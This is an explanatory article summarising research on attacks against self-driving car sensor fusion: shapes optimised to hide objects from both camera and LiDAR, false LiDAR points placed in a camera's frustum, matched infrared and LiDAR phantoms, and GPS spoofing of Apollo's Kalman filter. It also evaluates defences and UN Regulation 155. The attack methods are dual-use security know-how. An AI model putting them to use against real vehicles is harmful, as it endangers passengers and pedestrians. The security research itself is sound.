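If either sensor can make the car brake, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to fake a pedestrian. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. Either rule therefore makes one attack much harder than it would be against a single sensor, and the other easier. If the car must use one of these rules, it is better to let either sensor trigger braking, because hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily.

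A car could also respond in stages. It could brake hard when both sensors report an object. If only one does, it could slow gently while it gathers more data. In this example, an invented object would cause hard braking 6% of the time and gentle slowing 38% of the time. A hidden object would go unnoticed 6% of the time, and the car would slow gently another 38% of the time. Gentle slowing might not be enough if a pedestrian is close, so the car would have to respond more strongly at short range.

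A third sensor allows a majority vote. If the attacker can fool the radar with probability 0.1, again independently, the chance of fooling at least two of the three sensors is 9.8%, whether the attacker is hiding a real object or inventing a fake one. However, radar's low resolution makes it unreliable for some objects, and the sensors can't vote on the colour of a traffic light because only the cameras can measure it.

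All these figures depend on independence. In general,

*P*(both fooled) = *P*(camera fooled) × *P*(LiDAR fooled, given that the camera is fooled).

Suppose the attacker finds an object that fools the LiDAR only when it also fools the camera. It still fools the camera 30% of the time and the LiDAR 20% of the time, but the chance that it fools the LiDAR when it fools the camera rises from 20% to two thirds. Both sensors now fail together 20% of the time instead of 6%, so if either sensor can make the car brake, the attacker succeeds in hiding the object as often as against a car with no camera.

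### A shape that both sensors miss

Stickers barely affect LiDAR, and researchers had not shown that lasers aimed at a LiDAR could also fool a camera's detector. Cao and colleagues looked for something that would affect both sensors and chose an object's shape. A dent in a traffic cone changes how it appears in the camera image and which points LiDAR records from its surface.

The attack started with digital models of a cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. A program then moved points on each model's surface, by about 3.4 centimetres on average, to reduce the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores. The program didn't need the rule for combining the detections, because no rule can recover an object that neither detector reports. The attack was white-box, meaning that the program needed both detectors' internal parameters.

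The team tested four combinations of camera and LiDAR detectors, taken from Apollo and Autoware. They added each object digitally to 100 recorded street scenes, usually seven metres ahead of the car, roughly its braking distance at 25 mph. An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object. Attacks using the cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and those using the toy cars succeeded in 91% to 97%. Random dents of about the same size hid a cone only 8% of the time, so the attack's success depended on the computed shape.

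Toy cars designed for one combination also fooled the others about 75% of the time. This suggests that an attacker might succeed without knowing exactly which detectors a car uses, but the four combinations shared some components and all came from public software.

The physical tests were smaller. Early in the project, the team drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR around a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube. Apollo's LiDAR detector found it in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube. The team later lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors together on a miniature road, using a cone less than one sixth of its real size. Both detectors missed the shaped cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one found an ordinary cone at 19.

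In a simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h towards the shaped cone 100 times and hit it every time. It stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 runs. This shows that the missed detections lead to a crash in that setting, but the runs all used the same road and cone, so they test only one situation. Nobody tested the complete attack on a real car.

A separate emergency brake that uses radar might still stop the car, but Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. Adding radar to the fusion could also help, though the object's shape affects radar echoes too. They suggest using more cameras and LiDARs in different positions, since one shape would then have to fool detectors from several angles at once. A robotaxi with 13 cameras and four LiDARs may already have some of that protection, but they didn't test such an arrangement.

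Changing the software helped less. Smoothing the sensor data, which blurs small details, cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. Retraining one camera detector with examples of the attack cut the rate to 69%. The attacker had not adapted to either defence, so these modest improvements might not last.

### Where a camera can't contradict the LiDAR

An attacker doesn't always have to fool both the camera and the LiDAR. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that adds false LiDAR points which the car cannot detect by checking them against genuine camera data.

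The team first tried the kind of attack that had worked on LiDAR alone, placing false points close in front of the car without regard for the camera image. The attack usually failed against three of the four fusion models tested, with success rates generally below 5%. The fourth was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion is therefore a good defence when the camera image shows empty road where the LiDAR reports a car.

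A single camera measures direction but not distance. A point's horizontal position in the image is

*u* = *fX*/*Z*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *X* is the point's distance to the side and *Z* its distance ahead. A point one metre to the side and 20 metres ahead gives the same *u* as one two metres to the side and 40 metres ahead. The box that a detector draws around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a widening slice of space, called a frustum, that stretches away from the camera.

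The attack puts false LiDAR points inside that slice, in front of or behind a real car. The camera still shows a car in the right direction, so its data is consistent with the false points. In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 genuine points. Adding 20 false ones, scattered roughly seven metres behind it, made a fusion model report a car at the false position and fail to detect the real one.

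Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million variations on recorded street scenes, using seven detection models, four of which combined camera and LiDAR data. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one variation produced a false car. Between 40 and 60 metres, only one model did noticeably better. The attack could also make all but one of the models miss half of the real cars at 35 metres.

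The nearly 100% figure is the share of cars for which some combination of distance and number of points worked, not the share of attempts that succeeded. An attacker at the roadside can't try thousands of combinations on the same frame. But the points didn't need careful placement, since a random cluster worked about as well as the outline of a car. For almost all the models, the smallest successful cluster averaged fewer than 20 points.

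The team also used laser equipment to create false points behind a real car, but the laser and the target LiDAR were both stationary. To test the effect on driving, they added false points to simulator data and ran Apollo on the result. Apollo reported a new object close ahead, braked hard and stopped in its lane. Later road tests with automatic tracking showed that a laser can follow a moving LiDAR, but those tests did not include this attack.

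Measuring the distance with cameras as well could expose the trick. If a pair of cameras measured the car at 25 metres and the LiDAR measured it at 32, the disagreement would be obvious. But the software would have to compare the two distances for that particular car. LIFE, a published defence that uses two cameras, still has trouble with false points behind or very near a real object because it checks only selected points in the image.

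Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, told his university there was little risk of someone setting up lasers to trick individual passing cars, according to Duke University's *WARNING*. That seems right about pranksters, who have easier ways to stop a car.

### Matching false data for both sensors

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes an attack that fakes the same object for the camera and the LiDAR at once. One device would project an infrared image that the camera detects as a person or car, while another would add LiDAR points at the same place. The camera's data would then support the false LiDAR data instead of contradicting it.

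The two false signals have to line up in space and time. The attacker has to estimate how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other, and both signals must arrive within the short period that the software treats as one moment. The LiDAR that recorded the test data takes about a tenth of a second per scan. The attacker also has to keep updating both signals as the car moves. Strong sunlight can wash out the projected image.

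Khan and Hasan edited recorded data instead of building equipment. They pasted images of people and cars into 400 street scenes and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. It reported fake cars in 176 of 200 scenes and fake pedestrians in 166 of 200. The pedestrian detections had a mean confidence of 0.56, just above the 0.5 needed to count as a success, so a slightly stricter threshold could have rejected many of them.

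The 85.5% figure is weak evidence of how often a real attack would work, because the experiment assumed that both projections had already succeeded. The team copied the objects from other recordings, so the false data had much the same quality as genuine data, and a good detector should find most of the objects. Hallyburton and colleagues also classify the detector, PointPillars, as using LiDAR alone. Khan and Hasan describe a version that adds camera features to the points, but the LiDAR points alone may have accounted for many of the detections.

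The experiment does support the more limited conclusion that comparing the camera with the LiDAR would not expose matching false data of this quality, if an attacker could produce it. Building equipment to produce such data on a moving car is much harder than attacking either sensor alone.

Vanderbilt University reports that even less careful interference, such as a fixed laser pattern, can disrupt how software fuses camera and LiDAR data. This could be useful to someone who only wants to make the car hesitate.

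### False satellite signals

Cars combine sensors to work out their own position as well as to detect objects. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) targeted Apollo's positioning software, which uses a satellite receiver, an inertial unit and a program that matches LiDAR scans with a stored map. Civilian GPS signals had no built-in authentication, so a receiver could lock on to a stronger false signal. The team cites an investigation that counted 9,883 such incidents in Russia since 2016, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian vessels.

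Apollo combines the measurements with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the car's position from its last estimate and its movement, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*).

Here *x* is the predicted position, *z* the measured one, *P* the uncertainty of the prediction and *R* the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances (the square of the typical error). The more uncertain the prediction is, the more weight the filter gives to the measurement. The filter also has an outlier test, which rejects or limits a measurement if

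(*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*) > 3.84.

Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 10 centimetres and the satellite position has a typical error of 30. *K* is then 0.1, and the test rejects any satellite position more than 62 centimetres from the prediction. One false signal can therefore move the estimate by at most about 6 centimetres. If the prediction's typical error rises to 30 centimetres, *K* rises to 0.5 and the rejection limit to 83 centimetres, so one false signal can move the estimate by up to 42 centimetres.

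The team found the same pattern in Apollo's own software. With noise-free artificial data, the strongest ten-second attack moved the estimated position by less than 8 centimetres, because the LiDAR positions kept correcting it. In 76% of the ten-second periods from a recorded drive through Sunnyvale, California, an attack still could not create an error of 90 centimetres, the least needed to put a car off a local road. But in 14%, the error could exceed two metres.

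In those weak periods, the false signals dragged the position estimate so far off that the filter began rejecting the correct LiDAR position as an outlier. Without that measurement to correct it, the error grew exponentially. The team calls this a take-over effect, and it happened mainly when ordinary noise had increased the filter's uncertainty about the car's position.

An attacker following the car can't see inside the filter to find these periods. In the published method, the attacker therefore sends slightly false positions until the car drifts within its lane, which shows that the filter is vulnerable, and then increases the error quickly. The software tries to steer back to the centre of the lane, which moves the real car in the direction opposite to the false error.

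Shen and colleagues tested the method on six recorded drives, starting from every possible moment and allowing two minutes for each attack:

| Method | Error large enough to leave the road | Error large enough to enter the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage attack, best settings for each drive | At least 97% | At least 91.3% |
| Two-stage attack, settings chosen beforehand | 84.2% on average | 80.7% on average |
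| Random false positions, Sunnyvale drive only | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The first row gives results for an attacker who happens to know the best settings for that drive, so the second row is a better guide to a planned attack. Both rows count errors in the calculated position, because the team altered recorded data rather than attacking a car on the road. Still, the attack did far better than random false positions, which is good evidence that this kind of fusion can resist clumsy spoofing but remain vulnerable to someone who waits for a weak moment. The method also worked on two other Kalman filters, but these were so unstable that random false positions usually succeeded too.

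A camera could also check the car's calculated position by measuring the distance to the lane lines. If the software places the car in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane, each line should be 1.8 metres away. If that position is wrong by 90 centimetres to one side, one line would be 90 centimetres away and the other 2.7 metres. Worn paint or snow would sometimes make this comparison impossible. Apollo's perception software could not help in the study because the system used it only to detect obstacles and relied entirely on the positioning software to keep the car on the road.

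The filter's rejections are also evidence that a source is wrong. Apollo receives five LiDAR positions a second, so if it has rejected them all for five seconds, 25 measurements in a row have disagreed with its estimate. This doesn't show which source is wrong, because an outdated map could also make the LiDAR position wrong. But the car should at least slow down instead of continuing to rely on the satellite signal.

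### Checks over time, against physics and against shadows

A single false detection may disappear before the car reacts to it, because tracking programs predict where each object should be next and reject detections too far from that prediction. At five detections a second, a fake car that jumps seven metres between detections appears to move at 35 metres per second (126 km/h), which software can often rule out. But if the attacker moves it only one metre each time, its apparent speed is 5 metres per second.

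Hallyburton and colleagues tested their attack on a tracker that had a statistical check of this kind. In one case, they moved false points towards the car for two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight of the ten resulting detections. It then predicted a collision about a second later. In another, five false detections in one second made the vehicle ahead seem to accelerate away, which could lead a car on adaptive cruise control to speed up and close the gap. These two selected cases don't establish a success rate, but they show how an attacker can adapt to a check over time by making the false movement plausible.

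Other checks rely on physics. CARLO rejects a detected vehicle if too many laser pulses pass through it, and Shadow-Catcher examines the area behind a detected object, which a solid body should hide from the LiDAR. SVF changes the detector itself to give each point a confidence score based on how the scene looks from the front.

Hallyburton and colleagues ran about 25,000 attacks of the new type against each defence:

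| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Real vehicles wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO, with four fusion models | 99.8–100% | Not reported |
| SVF, with one LiDAR model | 90.3% | Not reported |
| Shadow-Catcher, with four fusion models | 57.8–90.5% | 64.4–96.9% |

The defences failed largely because the false points were in line with a real vehicle. Few pulses pass through a false car that stands behind a real one, and the empty area behind the false car looks natural.

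Shadow-Catcher's false alarms are the more serious problem, because a check that rejects most real vehicles would be more dangerous than the attack it was meant to stop. The results may somewhat understate the defence's performance, because the team had to rebuild it without the original code. They argue that the original evaluation was too favourable because it used the true positions of objects instead of a detector's imperfect estimates, and because the designers had tuned the defence on the test data. The later shadow check for erased objects did better but still raised false alarms too often for use in traffic.

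An attacker can also use a defence such as CARLO to hide a real object. If someone adds false points behind a real car, laser pulses seem to pass through the car, and CARLO may reject the car as fake. In simulations, this attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against cars 50 metres away, and the false points didn't have to form any particular pattern.

A failed check should therefore make the car slow down, as with noisy LiDAR data, but should not make it delete the object from its list. But if checks like Shadow-Catcher raised false alarms on most real vehicles, even slowing down for each one would make the car unusable.

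### What companies disclose and what UN rules require

Robotaxi companies say a good deal about their sensors but little about how their cars respond when those sensors disagree. Neither Waymo nor its competitors appear to have published how their driving models perform when someone deceives one or more sensors. Keeping the exact rules for handling disagreements secret may make an attack harder to design. Publishing overall success and false-alarm rates from an independent test would reveal much less than publishing those rules, and would show whether other robotaxis share Apollo's weaknesses.

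UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. They must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take proportionate measures against them and monitor for attacks. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite signals and false vehicle-to-vehicle messages. The corresponding measure is for the vehicle to check that messages are authentic and unaltered. The regulation also mentions manipulation of the information a sensor collects.

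The regulation doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks on cameras or LiDAR, or say how a car should combine its sensors. Digital signatures can authenticate messages but not laser echoes or painted signs, which carry no signature. Manufacturers therefore have to show how they dealt with the risks they identified, and much depends on how thoroughly the approval authority examines their work. The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, where Waymo runs most of its service.

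### Real objects pass every check

Better cross-checking would not have freed the Waymos in Denver, because the sensors agree about a real plastic cone. It looks like a cone to the cameras and returns LiDAR points from the right place. It also stays there from one frame to the next, blocks light and casts a normal shadow. A person who stands in front of the car to harass its passenger passes the same checks.

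In the worked example, the attacker had a 6% chance of faking an object if both sensors had to agree. An attacker who uses a real cone has a close to 100% chance of success, because both sensors correctly detect it. More accurate sensors would only raise the car's confidence that the cone is there.
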